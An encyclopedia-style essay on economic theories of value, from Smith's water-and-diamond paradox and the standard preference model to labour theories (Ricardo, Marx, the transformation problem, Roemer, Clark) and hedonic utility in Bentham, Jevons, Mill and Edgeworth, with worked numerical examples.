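# Value theories in economics and the dispute over what people's preferences contain

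## Value, utility and preference in economics

In economics, a theory of value explains why goods trade at the rates they do. Many economists also use it to judge which outcomes and policies are better than others. Classical economists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, such as Adam Smith and David Ricardo, traced value to the cost or effort of production, chiefly labour. From the 1870s, their successors instead traced it to the satisfaction a consumer gets from a good, and later only to how the consumer ranks that good against others. Veronese Passarella (2020), in *How are goods and services valued in economics?*, describes the ranking view as the dominant one today, in which value arises from individual consumers' preferences and their choices reveal those preferences.

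In economics, a preference is a ranking of one option against another, all things considered. Economists have worked out in great detail when a set of such rankings is consistent. They disagree over whether economics should also study the content of preferences, meaning what people want and why.

### Water and diamonds

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith noted that the word "value" has two meanings. It sometimes means an object's usefulness, which he called value in use, and sometimes the power to buy other goods that comes with owning the object, which he called value in exchange. An object can have much of one and little of the other. In a passage that The Victorian Web reprints, Smith wrote that "Nothing is more useful than water; but it will purchase scarce any thing", whereas a diamond has hardly any use but buys a great deal.

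Exchange value is a ratio. If a small diamond sells for 2,000 pounds and a loaf of bread for 2, the diamond's exchange value in bread is 1,000 loaves. That figure doesn't measure how much good a loaf or a diamond does anybody. A good must have some value in use to have a price, since, as Veronese Passarella points out, a good that nobody wants has no exchange value. But value in use does not determine the price, because water is more useful than diamonds and costs less.

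Smith looked for the missing explanation in the labour that goes into a good. The economists of the 1870s looked instead to the last unit consumed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), water is cheap because people in much of the world have so much of it that another glass matters little to them.

Smith also wrote in his example that the diamond has scarcely any use, a judgment many economists today would hesitate to repeat. The person who pays 2,000 pounds for it presumably disagrees, and an economist who thinks value comes from the buyer's own ranking has no obvious basis for saying the buyer is wrong.

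### The standard model of an agent

Most economists now work with a model in which an agent has preferences that rank the options, beliefs about which options are available and what each will lead to, and constraints such as a budget, the hours in a day or the law. The agent picks the highest-ranked option that the constraints allow. In *Philosophy of Economics*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this a variant of folk psychology that replaces desires with rankings. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and desire.

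The theory's two main requirements are that the ranking be complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Economists usually also assume that the ranking stays the same over the period they want to explain.

Suppose Ana can get to work by bicycle, bus or car, and ranks them in that order. On Monday she cycles. On Tuesday the bicycle has a flat tyre, so she takes the bus. On Wednesday the tyre is still flat, and she drives because she has read that the bus drivers are on strike, not knowing that they called it off the night before. Her ranking stayed the same on all three days, but a constraint changed her choice on Tuesday and a false belief changed it again on Wednesday. Someone who saw only the Wednesday trip, and didn't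 know what she had read, might conclude that she prefers driving to taking the bus.

Two of Ana's neighbours, Ben and Carla, have the same ranking as she does. Ana cycles because she enjoys it. Ben dislikes every minute of it and cycles so that the children at the school on his route breathe less exhaust. Carla cycles because she thinks she deserves to arrive cold and tired. All three rankings are complete and transitive, and the model does not distinguish between the three people. A fourth neighbour who ranked the car first and the bicycle last would meet the model's conditions equally well. An observer who knows only that these people's rankings are consistent cannot tell what any of them wants from the journey, or why.

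Hausman warns against inferring that people are selfish from the claim that they choose what they prefer. Whether a choice is self-interested depends on the content of the preferences behind it, and Ben's choice follows from his preferences just as strictly as Ana's does from hers. Hausman calls the bare theory of choice formal because it specifies only a structure, whereas a theory on which people pursue their own interest is substantive because it names an objective.

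The content of preferences matters for prediction as well as ethics. Suppose the city puts electric buses on the route. Ben may well switch to the bus, but Ana probably will not. An economist who had written down only "bicycle, bus, car" for each of them would have had no reason to expect the difference. The economist can split "bus" into "diesel bus" and "electric bus", but would already need some idea of what Ben cares about to know to make that split.

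The same difficulty arises in experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bargaining game in which one player proposes a division of 10 dollars and the other may refuse. After a refusal, the sum drops to 5 dollars and the second player makes a proposal. If the first player refuses it, both get nothing. Second players commonly reject opening offers such as 7 dollars for the proposer and 3 for themselves, then propose 2.50 each. If they prefer more money to less, this looks inconsistent, because they have given up 3 dollars for a chance of 2.50. The inconsistency disappears if they rejected "3 dollars in a raw deal" and asked for "2.50 in a fair one".

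That is surely the sensible way to read the behaviour, but it needs limits. Someone who chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X could always reply that X when the alternative is Y is a different option from X when the alternative is Z. No pattern of choice would then violate transitivity. The philosopher John Broome has therefore argued that rationality also needs substantive principles about which differences between options may count. If he is right, a test of consistency depends on some view of what a person can reasonably care about, and economists cannot be quite as neutral about the content of preferences as the formal conditions suggest.

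Scholars disagree even about what a preference is. Hausman holds that preferences in economics are total comparative evaluations, meaning a person's judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), rejects this and argues that economists need no explicit definition of that kind. Both views leave open what any particular person's preferences contain.

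### Three meanings of "utility"

Economists express preferences in numbers and call the numbers utility, a word whose meaning has changed over time. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, starts from plain English, where it means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. Later economists applied the word to the person instead of the object, so that someone's utility came to mean the good she gets rather than a thing's power to produce it. Writers who follow Bentham in treating that good as pleasure minus pain mean hedonic utility, an amount of something a person feels.

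In most modern economic theory, "utility" only describes how an agent ranks options. A utility function U assigns a number to each option so that U(X) > U(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y, and U(X) = U(Y) exactly when the agent is indifferent. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent Ana's ranking of bicycle, bus and car, but 900, 2 and 1.5 represent it just as well. The second set doesn't show that she is especially keen on cycling, because the numbers record only the order. Economists therefore call this ordinal utility. Nobody pursues utility in this sense, because "Ana maximises utility" means only that she takes the available option she ranks highest. The economist David Friedman writes in *Utility* that an apple has more utility to him than an orange if he would choose the apple. He expects people usually to choose what makes them happy, so utility in this sense should go closely with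 happiness, but the two are not the same.

The remaining meaning is welfare, how well a person's life goes for that person. It appears when economists rank whole states of society. They write a social welfare function as W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), with one entry for each person, and call it utilitarian if it adds up the entries. Broome observes in *Lessons from economics* that each u has to stand for a person's well-being, because utilitarianism is about the sum of people's well-being, not the sum of the numbers that represent their rankings.

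Ben's bicycle ride on a wet morning shows how much hedonic utility, ordinal utility and welfare can differ. He gets no pleasure from the ride, so his hedonic utility is low. He ranks the bicycle first, so it has the highest number on his ordinal index. If he catches pneumonia, his welfare falls, however much the ride helped the schoolchildren.

Broome thinks that using "utility" for both a person's preferences and her good has done real harm. Economists commonly assume that whatever she prefers is better for her, and he suspects that the shared word makes this assumption seem safer than it is. His main example concerns risk. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average, weighted by probability. Kenneth Arrow saw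 no reason to think these numbers measure how good the outcomes are for her. He pointed out in 1951 that one could square every number and describe the same person as maximising the average of the square roots. In his view, the original scale is convenient for describing behaviour but has no special standing in ethics. John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that the numbers do have a legitimate place in ethics, because they show how much importance a person attaches to her various goals.

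Broome sides with Arrow here. If the numbers measured a person's good, a guaranteed hour of something worthwhile would be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none, but the guaranteed hour is quite plausibly better. Broome thinks Harsanyi could have made a stronger argument, but that the one Harsanyi gave relies on treating a technical term as if it were ordinary English.

### Explaining behaviour and judging outcomes

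Economists call a claim positive if it is about what is the case, and normative if it is about what ought to be or what would be better. "A lower bus fare will take 500 cars off the road" is a positive claim, even if it is false, while "The city should lower the fare" is normative. Most economists regard their subject as mostly positive, and think it helps policy makers choose how to pursue their goals but not which goals to pursue. Lionel Robbins wrote an influential defence of separating economics from ethics in the 1930s.

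The standard model has both descriptive and normative uses. Economists use it to explain and predict what people do. They also use it as a theory of rationality, on which a person who chooses against her own ranking has made a mistake. Hausman counts this as a normative theory, though one about prudence rather than morality. Governments also appraise projects by how well they satisfy people's preferences, so the same ranking is used to explain choices and to judge policies. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and ethics* (1998) describes this use in policy as controversial because it equates a person's well-being with the satisfaction of her preferences.

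Hausman sets out the steps that make it seem natural to equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. He considers a person who has a consistent ranking and is self-interested, so that she prefers A to B if and only if she believes A serves her interests better. She also knows all the relevant facts, so her belief is true. If her welfare is the same as her interests, then A is better for her than B if and only if she prefers A.

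The formal model supplies only the starting point of this argument. An economist who moves from "they chose it" to "it was better for them" also assumes that people are self-interested and fully informed, whether or not these assumptions appear in the model. Self-interest is an assumption about the content of preferences, and Ben is a counterexample. The assumption of full knowledge concerns beliefs, and it fails for Ana on Wednesday, when she drove past a bus that was running after all.

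### Three stances towards the content of preferences

Many economists take the content of preferences as given. In a passage quoted in Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Milton Friedman defended this as a division of labour in which psychologists study how wants form and economists trace what follows from a given set of wants. He argued only that economists can set aside what causes wants and whether they are wise, so long as the simplification sheds light and helps them to predict. If economists also measure welfare by people's existing preferences, a government can never make people better off by overruling what they want, which leaves no case for paternalism.

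Others specify what preferences contain, as economists who officially take wants as given often do too when they need a definite prediction. John Stuart Mill described political economy as the study of people in pursuit of wealth, with an allowance for their dislike of work and their taste for costly indulgences. Consumers in modern textbooks prefer more goods to fewer. Neither assumption follows from completeness and transitivity, since a hermit who gives everything away can still have a consistent ranking. Adding content to the theory yields more predictions about markets and makes it easier to refute.

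Another group holds that economists have to judge preferences, or at least ask what kind of preference they are dealing with. The economist Amartya Sen is the best-known critic of the bare model on this point. In *Rational fools* (1977) he attacked what he called definitional egoism, which is often called rational choice. If an economist defines a person's utility by her choices, she maximises her own utility as long as her choices are consistent, so calling her an egoist no longer describes her motives. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen objected that economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He wrote that a person with no use for the distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool".

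Many economists never ask what preferences contain, and on Friedman's division of labour they have no need to. Critics dispute that economists can leave the question aside. Albert and Hahnel accept Friedman's test, that an approach should be judged by its results, but think his policy fails it. In their view, comparing the welfare that different economic systems produce depends largely on understanding how those systems shape what people want. Successful prediction does not answer this objection. Wants may stay stable long enough for an economist to forecast next year's demand for bus tickets, but over a generation, advertising and upbringing may lead people to want whatever firms already sell. An economy where that had happened would score well on preference satisfaction for that reason alone.

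## Labour and cost theories of value

A labour theory of value explains a good's exchange value by the work that goes into it. A cost theory adds the producer's other costs, chiefly profit on capital and rent on land. In both, buyers' wants determine whether a good sells and how much of it producers make, but not its long-run exchange value. If demand for chairs doubles, the price may jump for a few months, but it falls back to the cost of making a chair as more carpenters set up shop. An economist who accepts either theory can therefore explain the long-run price of chairs with almost no knowledge of why people want them.

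### Labour as a title to property

The moral idea that labour gives people ownership is older than the labour theory of prices. In the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke based it on natural law, the moral rules that hold whether or not any government has enacted them. He argued that God gave the earth to everyone in common, but that each person owns himself and therefore his labour. Someone who gathers acorns mixes his labour with them and so comes to own them, but he must leave "enough, and as good" for others and take no more than he can use before it spoils.

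Locke also guessed that labour accounts for nine-tenths of the useful products of the earth, and for ninety-nine hundredths of most goods. By "value" he meant usefulness here. He was comparing an acre sown with wheat to an acre lying waste, which doesn't explain the rates at which goods exchange. Later writers combined his claims with a theory of price. If labour both creates value and gives the labourer title to it, it isn't obvious why employers and landlords should get a share.

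Locke did not draw that conclusion. He listed "the Turfs my Servant has cut" among the things that his own labour had made his, so he evidently thought a master could acquire the product of another man's work. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out a separate gap in the mixing argument. A person who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea mixes something he owns with something he doesn't, but he loses the juice without gaining the sea.

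### Smith's hunters

In the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith imagined a nation of hunters in which killing a beaver usually takes twice as much labour as killing a deer. One beaver should then exchange for two deer.

Competition between hunters would produce this ratio. Suppose it takes two days to kill a beaver and one to kill a deer. If a beaver exchanged for three deer, a deer hunter could spend two days on a beaver and swap it for three deer, when two days of hunting deer would have brought him only two. Hunters would switch to beaver, beavers would become plentiful and deer scarce, and the ratio would fall back to two deer per beaver. The argument assumes nothing about whether people like beaver better than venison, but it does assume that hunters want more game for less work and mind a day of one hunt about as much as a day of the other. Smith allowed for differences in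 the work by noting that an hour of especially hard or skilled work may exchange for two hours of ordinary work.

Smith confined the rule to an "early and rude state of society", before anyone had accumulated capital or made land private property. In that society, the hunter keeps everything he catches. Once an employer advances materials and wages, the price must also cover his profit, and once land is private, it must usually cover a landlord's rent. Smith's theory for his own society was therefore a cost theory, in which price is made up of wages, profit and rent.

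Adam Smith denied that profit is merely a wage for supervising, and illustrated this with two workshops. Each employs twenty men at £15 a year, £300 in all, but one uses materials worth £700 and the other materials worth £7,000. If the usual profit is 10 per cent of the outlay, the first owner expects £100 and the second £730, though the supervising may be much the same. A year's work by twenty men therefore adds £400 to the price of the materials in one workshop and £1,030 in the other.

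Smith also used labour to measure value. The labour embodied in a good is the work it took to make. The labour it commands is the work its owner can buy by selling it. Suppose a coat takes ten days to make and sells for 15 shillings, and a day's work costs 1 shilling. The coat embodies ten days of labour and commands fifteen. Among the hunters the two figures would be equal, and they differ only when part of the price goes to profit and rent.

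Smith thought labour a good measure of value because an hour of ordinary work, at any time or place, requires the worker to give up the same portion of his "ease, his liberty, and his happiness". This is a claim about what people want, though the theory was supposed to explain value without one. It assumes that work is a sacrifice, and an equal one for everybody, which does not hold for a carpenter who likes his trade.

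### Ricardo's stricter version

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo kept labour embodied as a measure of value and rejected labour commanded. He argued that if machinery cut the labour needed to make shoes and clothing to a quarter, their prices would probably fall by 75 per cent, but workers would not end up with four coats each instead of one, because competition and a growing population would soon lower wages. The labour that a good can buy therefore changes with wages, which makes it no steadier a measure than gold or corn.

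Ricardo also extended the theory beyond the example of the hunters. Even hunters need weapons, and the labour of making a weapon gradually adds to the value of the animals killed with it. The value of a pair of stockings includes the work of growing the cotton, shipping it, spinning it and weaving it, together with a share of the work that built the ship and the machines. The theory therefore treats capital as past labour. Ricardo argued that neither who owns the capital nor whether the owners take half the product or an eighth alters how many stockings exchange for a hat, because high or low profits would "operate equally on both employments".

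Ricardo left rare statues, old coins and wines from a particular soil out of his labour theory of value, because no amount of work can produce more of them. Their prices vary with the wealth and inclinations of the people who want them. Ricardo thought such goods were a very small part of the market, but the exception shows that his theory depends on producers being able to make more of a good when its price rises. Where they can't, buyers' wants affect the price.

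Differences in skill are harder for the theory to handle. Ricardo said that the market had long ago settled how much a jeweller's day of work counts relative to a common labourer's, and that this scale hardly changes. A stable scale is enough to explain why a price has changed over ten years, but using it to explain the price itself looks circular, because the theorist uses market wages to measure the labour and then uses the labour to explain market prices.

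### Marx on surplus value

Karl Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that a good's value depends only on socially necessary labour time, the time a worker of average skill needs to make it with the usual methods. Cloth made by a slow weaver is therefore worth no more than the same cloth made by a faster one. He also argued that labour counts as value only in a society where people produce for exchange, so he did not regard value as a natural property of the products of labour.

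Marx wanted to explain how capitalists as a class end up with more than they put in, even if everything trades at its value and nobody gains by buying and selling. His answer was that employers buy labour power, the capacity to work for a day, rather than labour itself. The value of labour power is the labour needed to produce what the worker lives on. Suppose a day's food, housing and clothing embody four hours of work, and the working day is eight hours. The employer pays the equivalent of four hours and receives a product containing eight hours of new labour. The other four hours are surplus value, the source of profit, interest and rent. Marx called the ratio of surplus to paid labour the rate of exploitation, which here is 4/4, or 100 per cent.

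Marx thought that the worker is exploited even when he gets the full market value of what he sells, so honest dealing and higher wages would not end exploitation. The worker agrees to the bargain because he owns no tools or land and has no other way to live.

### Equal labour at unequal prices

Ricardo's claim that profits affect all goods equally is true only if producers tie up capital for the same time and in the same proportions. Suppose two goods each require 100 in wages, paid at the start. The first sells after one year and the second, such as a maturing wine, after two. If capital must earn the same rate r everywhere, a good that takes t years sells for 100 × (1 + r)^t.

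| Rate of profit | Price after one year | Price after two years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 110 | 121 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 120 | 144 | 1.2 |

The labour is the same in every row, but the prices match it only when profit is zero. The ratio between the prices changes with the rate of profit, even though production does not change.

Ricardo knew about the difficulty. According to Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, he told James Mill that he had been "beyond measure puzzled to find out the law of price". He was struck by the "curious effect" that a rise in wages could lower the price of goods made chiefly with machinery. The table shows a version of this effect. If higher wages push profit down from 20 to 10 per cent, the price of the slow good falls from 1.2 to 1.1 times that of the quick one. Ricardo decided that such effects were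 small, at most 6 or 7 per cent, and kept labour as the main cause of changes in price. His position is defensible as an approximation, but it gives up the claim that labour alone fixes exchange value.

Marx addressed the problem in the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894. He argued that labour determines the total value and competition determines how it is shared out. At 10 per cent, the two goods sell for 231 together. If prices were proportional to labour, each would sell for 115.50. The quick good sells for 5.50 less than this and the slow one for 5.50 more, so on Marx's reading 5.50 of surplus value has moved from one capitalist to the other. Economists call the task of deriving prices from labour values the transformation problem.

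The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk replied in 1896 that this contradicted the first volume. He argued that if goods don't exchange in proportion to labour, it doesn't help that the deviations cancel out. In 1907 Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz found a technical fault. Marx had adjusted the prices of finished goods but left machines and workers' food at their labour values, although capitalists buy those at adjusted prices too. Once the inputs are corrected, total price can equal total value, or total profit can equal total surplus value, but in general not both.

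Marxists have answered in several ways. Andrew Kliman and others value inputs at the prices capitalists actually paid for them in the previous period, which makes both totals equal. Critics say that the definitions now guarantee the result. Others, following Diane Elson, deny that Marx was trying to explain individual prices at all. They read him as asking why work takes the form of value in a market society. Sowell (2014), in *Marx's Capital After One Hundred Years*, puts Böhm-Bawerk's "refutation" in quotation marks and complains that people go on reproducing it while *Capital* remains little understood. He may be right about the reading of Marx, but a theory that no longer predicts relative prices can't compete with one that does. Ian Steedman also argued in 1977 that there is no need to work out labour values first. An economist can calculate prices and the rate of profit directly from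 the methods of production and the goods that workers' wages buy.

### Exploitation without the price theory

The economist John Roemer accepted that labour does not explain prices but still used it to measure exploitation. In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), he compared the labour a person performs with the labour embodied in the goods their income can buy. Someone who works eight hours a day and can buy goods containing only five hours of labour is exploited, while someone who works two and can buy goods containing ten is an exploiter. The definition takes prices from an ordinary market model, so it does not require them to be proportional to labour. In Roemer's basic models, unequal ownership of property is enough to lead people with little of it to sell their labour and be exploited, while those with a lot hire others.

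Roemer proved that in an economy able to produce a surplus, one could measure value in steel or corn instead of labour and show that it too is "exploited", in the sense that producing a unit of it uses up less than a unit. Singling out labour therefore needs a moral reason in addition to the arithmetic.

Roemer later found a worse problem, which arises when people's preferences differ. Suppose a poor man cares mostly for leisure and a rich man is eager to work. The rich man puts all his own capital to use, then borrows the poor man's small stock and pays him interest. By the labour count, the poor man exploits the rich one. Roemer concluded that the injustice lies in the unequal initial ownership, and that flows of labour are at best a rough sign of it. Even the surviving use of labour accounting therefore depends on assuming that rich and poor want roughly similar things.

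### What the theories implied about profit

Ricardo treated wages and profits as shares of one product, so that one could rise only if the other fell. The English radical Thomas Hodgskin turned this into an accusation. *The Marginalist Assault on Classical Political Economy*, a partisan defence of the labour theory, quotes his claim that it is profits, the capitalist's share, "which is opposed to wages". King, in *Utopian or scientific?*, counts Hodgskin and the other so-called Ricardian Socialists as a neglected third influence on Marx, alongside classical economics and Hegel's philosophy.

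Economists who traced value to the consumer's satisfaction, as Jevons did from the 1870s, removed the premise that labour creates all value. In a 1956 remark that Bernstein (2019) uses as an epigraph in *Professionalizing Economics*, Joan Robinson wrote that economists had turned from the study of national wealth to a theory of value for "deep-seated political reasons" but also for a "purely technical, intellectual reason". The table above is a good example of a technical reason. The dates also make it doubtful that these economists were simply answering the socialists, since Marx himself, according to Hollander in *Economics and Ideology*, judged that Ricardian economics had ended by 1830.

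In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark set out to answer the socialist charge that employers rob workers of what they produce. He granted that if the charge were true, every right-minded person should become a socialist. His defence was the theory of marginal productivity, which says that under competition each worker earns what the last worker hired adds to output. Suppose a first baker working with an oven produces 60 loaves a day, a second adds 50 and a third adds 40. If the wage is 40 loaves, the owner hires all three, pays them 120 of the 150 loaves and keeps 30. In Clark's view, each baker has received what he creates, and the remaining 30 loaves are the product of the oven.

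Clark's theory is a useful account of hiring, and most economists still teach some form of it, but it is a weak theory of just wages. If a fourth baker arrives and adds 30 loaves, the wage falls to 30. The first three bakers work as before, but each now "creates" ten fewer loaves, and the owner's share doubles to 60. A defender of Clark can reply that an extra baker is worth less when there are more bakers, and that wages should reflect this so that people go where they are most useful. But that argument is about efficiency, not about each person keeping what he made. And even if 30 loaves are due to the oven, that doesn't show that its owner deserves them.

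*Metamorphoses* (2010), a history of the concept of labour, raises a different objection to treating labour as one more input with a price. A labour contract does not fix how much work the employer will get. Marx's distinction between labour and the capacity for it concerns this point, and the distinction holds even though his price theory failed.

The historian of economic thought E. K. Hunt argued that similar theories of price can carry opposed social philosophies. Smith's division of price into wages, profit and rent can illustrate this. One reader may see three contributors each receiving a due share, while another may notice Smith's remark that landlords "love to reap where they never sowed" and see profit and rent as deductions from what workers produce. A shared moral philosophy does not settle such disagreements either. Hunt's *Pure Versus Eclectic Utilitarianism* describes how two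 nineteenth-century utilitarians responded to socialism and the labour theory. Frédéric Bastiat defended laissez-faire on utilitarian grounds and saw no need for another theory of value, while John Stuart Mill worked the labour theory into a utilitarianism that favoured reform.

Economists can explain prices without either moral reading, though Gunnar Myrdal suspected that value theories had always carried political ideals into economics. Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist at Cambridge, showed in 1960 how to derive relative prices from the methods of production once either the wage or the rate of profit is set from outside the equations. Each row of the small table above also gives a consistent set of prices, which an economist can calculate without deciding whether the capitalist earned his 10 per cent or took it from the workers.

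## Utility as pleasure

Economists who traced value to the consumer had to explain what consumers get from goods, and their first answer was pleasure. They took this idea from Bentham, who opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by claiming that pain and pleasure determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. Philosophers call the claim about what is good ethical hedonism and the claim about what moves people psychological hedonism. A person can accept either without the other, as a puritan might who believes that everyone pursues pleasure but thinks it wrong to do so.

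### Bentham's sum

Bentham held that a pleasure or pain matters more to the person who feels it if it is more intense, longer, more certain or nearer in time. To judge an act, he also considered fecundity, the chance that a pleasure leads to more pleasure or a pain to more pain, and purity, the chance that the opposite feeling does not follow. He then added extent, the number of people affected. His method was to add up each person's pleasures, subtract their pains and sum the results for everyone.

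Suppose a council is considering an open-air concert. Two hundred people would enjoy it for two hours at an intensity of 3, and 40 neighbours would endure it for two hours at an intensity of 10. The pleasure comes to 200 × 2 × 3 = 1,200 and the pain to 40 × 2 × 10 = 800, so the balance is 400 in favour, leaving aside any effects the next day. But Bentham's procedure provides no way to measure these intensities, or to check that one neighbour's 10 is the same as another's.

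Bentham did not expect anyone to do the whole sum before every judgement or law, only to keep it in view. He also thought that property owners already reasoned this way, since an estate is worth more if possession will last longer, is more certain or will begin sooner. But he added that buyers never consider the intensity of the pleasures an estate may bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. This admission is awkward because intensity is the hardest part of the sum to find by any other means.

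### Jevons's mechanics

In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), Jevons described his theory as "the mechanics of utility and self-interest". He kept intensity and duration from Bentham's measures of pleasure, and defined a quantity of feeling as intensity multiplied by time, or the area under a curve when the intensity varies. He treated certainty as a probability and nearness as a fraction that reduces the influence of distant feelings. He left out fecundity, purity and extent, which he considered important for morals but unnecessary for economics.

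Dropping extent made the biggest difference. Jevons thought that one person's mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another's without anyone being able to tell, so he left comparisons of feeling between people out of his theory. He also limited economics to what he called "the lowest rank of feelings", the ordinary wants that people try to supply with the least labour. He thought a duty to family or country could rightly override these wants, but deciding when it does would take a "higher calculus" that he did not attempt.

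Jevons admitted that a unit of pleasure is hard even to conceive, but he argued that physicists don't observe gravity directly either and measure it by the motion of a pendulum. "The will is our pendulum", he wrote, and market prices record its swings. He had already argued in 1866 that choosing one course over another proves that we expect it to bring the greatest balance of pleasure. He did not need to know anyone's total pleasure, only when two small pleasures are about equal, which a person shows by hesitating between them.

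Sen's objection to definitional egoism applies here too. If choice is the only evidence of which pleasure is greater, we must conclude that Ben, who dislikes cycling but chooses it, finds it the more pleasant option. Jevons recognised this difficulty, remarking that if we call every motive that attracts us a pleasure and every motive that deters us a pain, nobody can deny that pleasure and pain govern all action. But then we cannot learn anything from psychological hedonism about what Ben wants.

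### The last unit

The total utility of a good is all the pleasure a person gets from the quantity she has. Its marginal utility is the pleasure a little more would add. If u is the total utility of a quantity x, marginal utility is the gain Δu divided by the small addition Δx, or du/dx as Δx approaches zero. Jevons called it the "final degree of utility".

Jevons illustrated the difference between total and marginal utility by dividing a day's food into ten parts. A person who loses the last tenth hardly notices, losing a second is unpleasant, and after losing several more she is close to starving. Food as a whole keeps her alive, so its total utility is enormous, but the marginal utility of the last tenth is small. Jevons held that the marginal utility of every good eventually falls as the quantity grows, though he thought the desire for art, science and curiosities had hardly any limit.

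From this he worked out how a sensible person divides a stock of barley between beer and bread. If the last bushel would do more good as bread, she moves it, and she stops when the last bushel is equally useful either way. The same reasoning applies to spending money. Suppose a coffee costs £2 and a sandwich £4, and at present another coffee would add 6 units of utility while the last sandwich adds 8. Coffee then yields 3 units per pound and sandwiches 2. Giving up one sandwich loses 8 units and pays for two coffees, which add nearly 12. As the buyer goes on switching, the marginal utility of coffee falls and that of sandwiches rises, until

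MU₁ / p₁ = MU₂ / p₂

where MU is the marginal utility of each good and p is its price. Jevons noted that such equations often fail, because a person may do best to put everything into a single use. A shopper who thinks even one sandwich is not worth £4 buys none. He also expected to see smooth adjustments only in the averages for large populations, since one household may ignore a rise in the price of sugar for months and then give up sugar altogether.

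The rule solves the puzzle of water and diamonds. Rearranged, it means the ratio of two prices equals the ratio of the marginal utilities. If a litre of tap water costs 0.2 pence and a small diamond £2,000, then for someone who buys both, the diamond adds a million times as much utility as the last litre of water. Water may still do her more good in total, because the first litre of the day keeps her alive, though by the hundredth she is washing the car. Diamonds are scarce, so people stop buying them while another would still add a good deal of utility. In a desert, as Jevons pointed out, water has great purchasing power too. In his terms, Smith's value in use is total utility, and the rate at which goods exchange depends on marginal utility.

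Jevons held that labour affects value indirectly, by changing the supply of a good and so its marginal utility. In Smith's example, a day's hunting brings in one deer or half a beaver, so a hunter divides his days until one more deer is worth as much to him as half a beaver. A beaver then has twice the marginal utility of a deer and exchanges for two deer. The labour required determines this ratio, while the hunters' tastes determine how many beavers they kill. Jevons's theory therefore gives Smith's answer where Smith's conditions hold, and it also covers the rare statues that Ricardo had to leave out.

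Jevons applied the same method to time. His example was a ship that is short of food and will be at sea for at least ten days and perhaps as many as thirty. He multiplied the marginal utility of each day's ration by the probability that the crew will still be at sea that day, and set the products equal, so the crew should plan equal rations for the first ten days and smaller ones afterwards. In his view, a person of perfect good sense would make no allowance for distance in time beyond this uncertainty, but real people care less about a feeling merely because it is in the future. Although he had claimed to treat "men not as they ought to be, but as they are", he was also using a standard for how they ought to choose.

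When two people trade, each compares only his own pleasures. If ten pounds of corn exchange for one pound of beef, they go on trading until, for each of them, another ten pounds of corn would give as much pleasure as another pound of beef. Nobody has to know which of them gains more. A millionaire and a pensioner who shop at the same prices may both follow this rule, though the last £1 she spends probably matters far more to her than the last £1 he spends matters to him.

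### Higher pleasures

Mill agreed with Bentham that only pleasure is desirable in itself, but he denied that pleasures differ only in amount. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he argued that pleasures of the intellect and imagination are of a higher quality than those of the body. He counted one pleasure as higher in quality than another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other that they could enjoy.

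It is hard to represent on a single scale the claim that a higher pleasure outweighs any quantity of a lower one. If a higher pleasure is worth 1,000,000 units and a pleasant evening at the pub is worth 1, then 1,000,001 evenings outweigh the higher pleasure. Raising the first number only increases how many evenings are needed. One solution is for each further evening to add less, so that the total has a ceiling, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Another is to rank lives by their higher pleasures and use the lower ones only to break ties. That ranking is complete and transitive, but if both kinds of pleasure vary continuously, it cannot be represented by assigning a single number to each life.

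Jevons partly agreed with Mill. He thought a single higher pleasure could cancel a vast quantity of lower pains, and he tried to keep the problem out of economics by dealing only with the lowest feelings. But people buy concert tickets and gin out of the same wages, and they buy fewer tickets when the price rises. This is evidence against Mill if he meant that every extra hour of music outranks any amount of gin, but not against the more plausible claim that a music lover would not give up music altogether for any amount of gin, because she never faces that choice when shopping.

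A different objection concerns what makes the higher pleasures better. If they are better because they are more pleasant, then the difference in quality is just a difference in quantity. If something else makes them better, such as the sense of dignity Mill mentioned, then pleasure is not the only thing worth wanting.

### The case for equal incomes

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth restored the dimension that Jevons had dropped. He proposed as a unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he counted every such unit as equal, whoever feels it. He regarded this equality as a first principle that nobody can prove. The total to be maximised is then

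∫∫∫ dp dn dt

where dp is a just noticeable increment of pleasure, dn a person and dt a moment. Edgeworth conceded that such units are hard to pick out in practice. The principle also has an odd consequence. If one diner can distinguish ten steps between a dull meal and a superb one and another can distinguish only two, it gives the first diner five times the pleasure, when he may simply be more discriminating.

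If different people's utility can be measured in a common unit, falling marginal utility becomes an argument for redistribution. Suppose two people have incomes of £100 and £25, and each person's utility is the square root of their income. Their utilities are 10 and 5, which total 15. If they split the £125 equally, each has £62.50 and a utility of about 7.9, and the total rises to about 15.8. The first pound transferred lowers the richer person's utility by about 0.05 and raises the poorer person's by about 0.1.

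The conclusion depends on the premises that both people have the same utility function, that a unit of utility for one equals a unit for the other, and that redistribution does not reduce total income.

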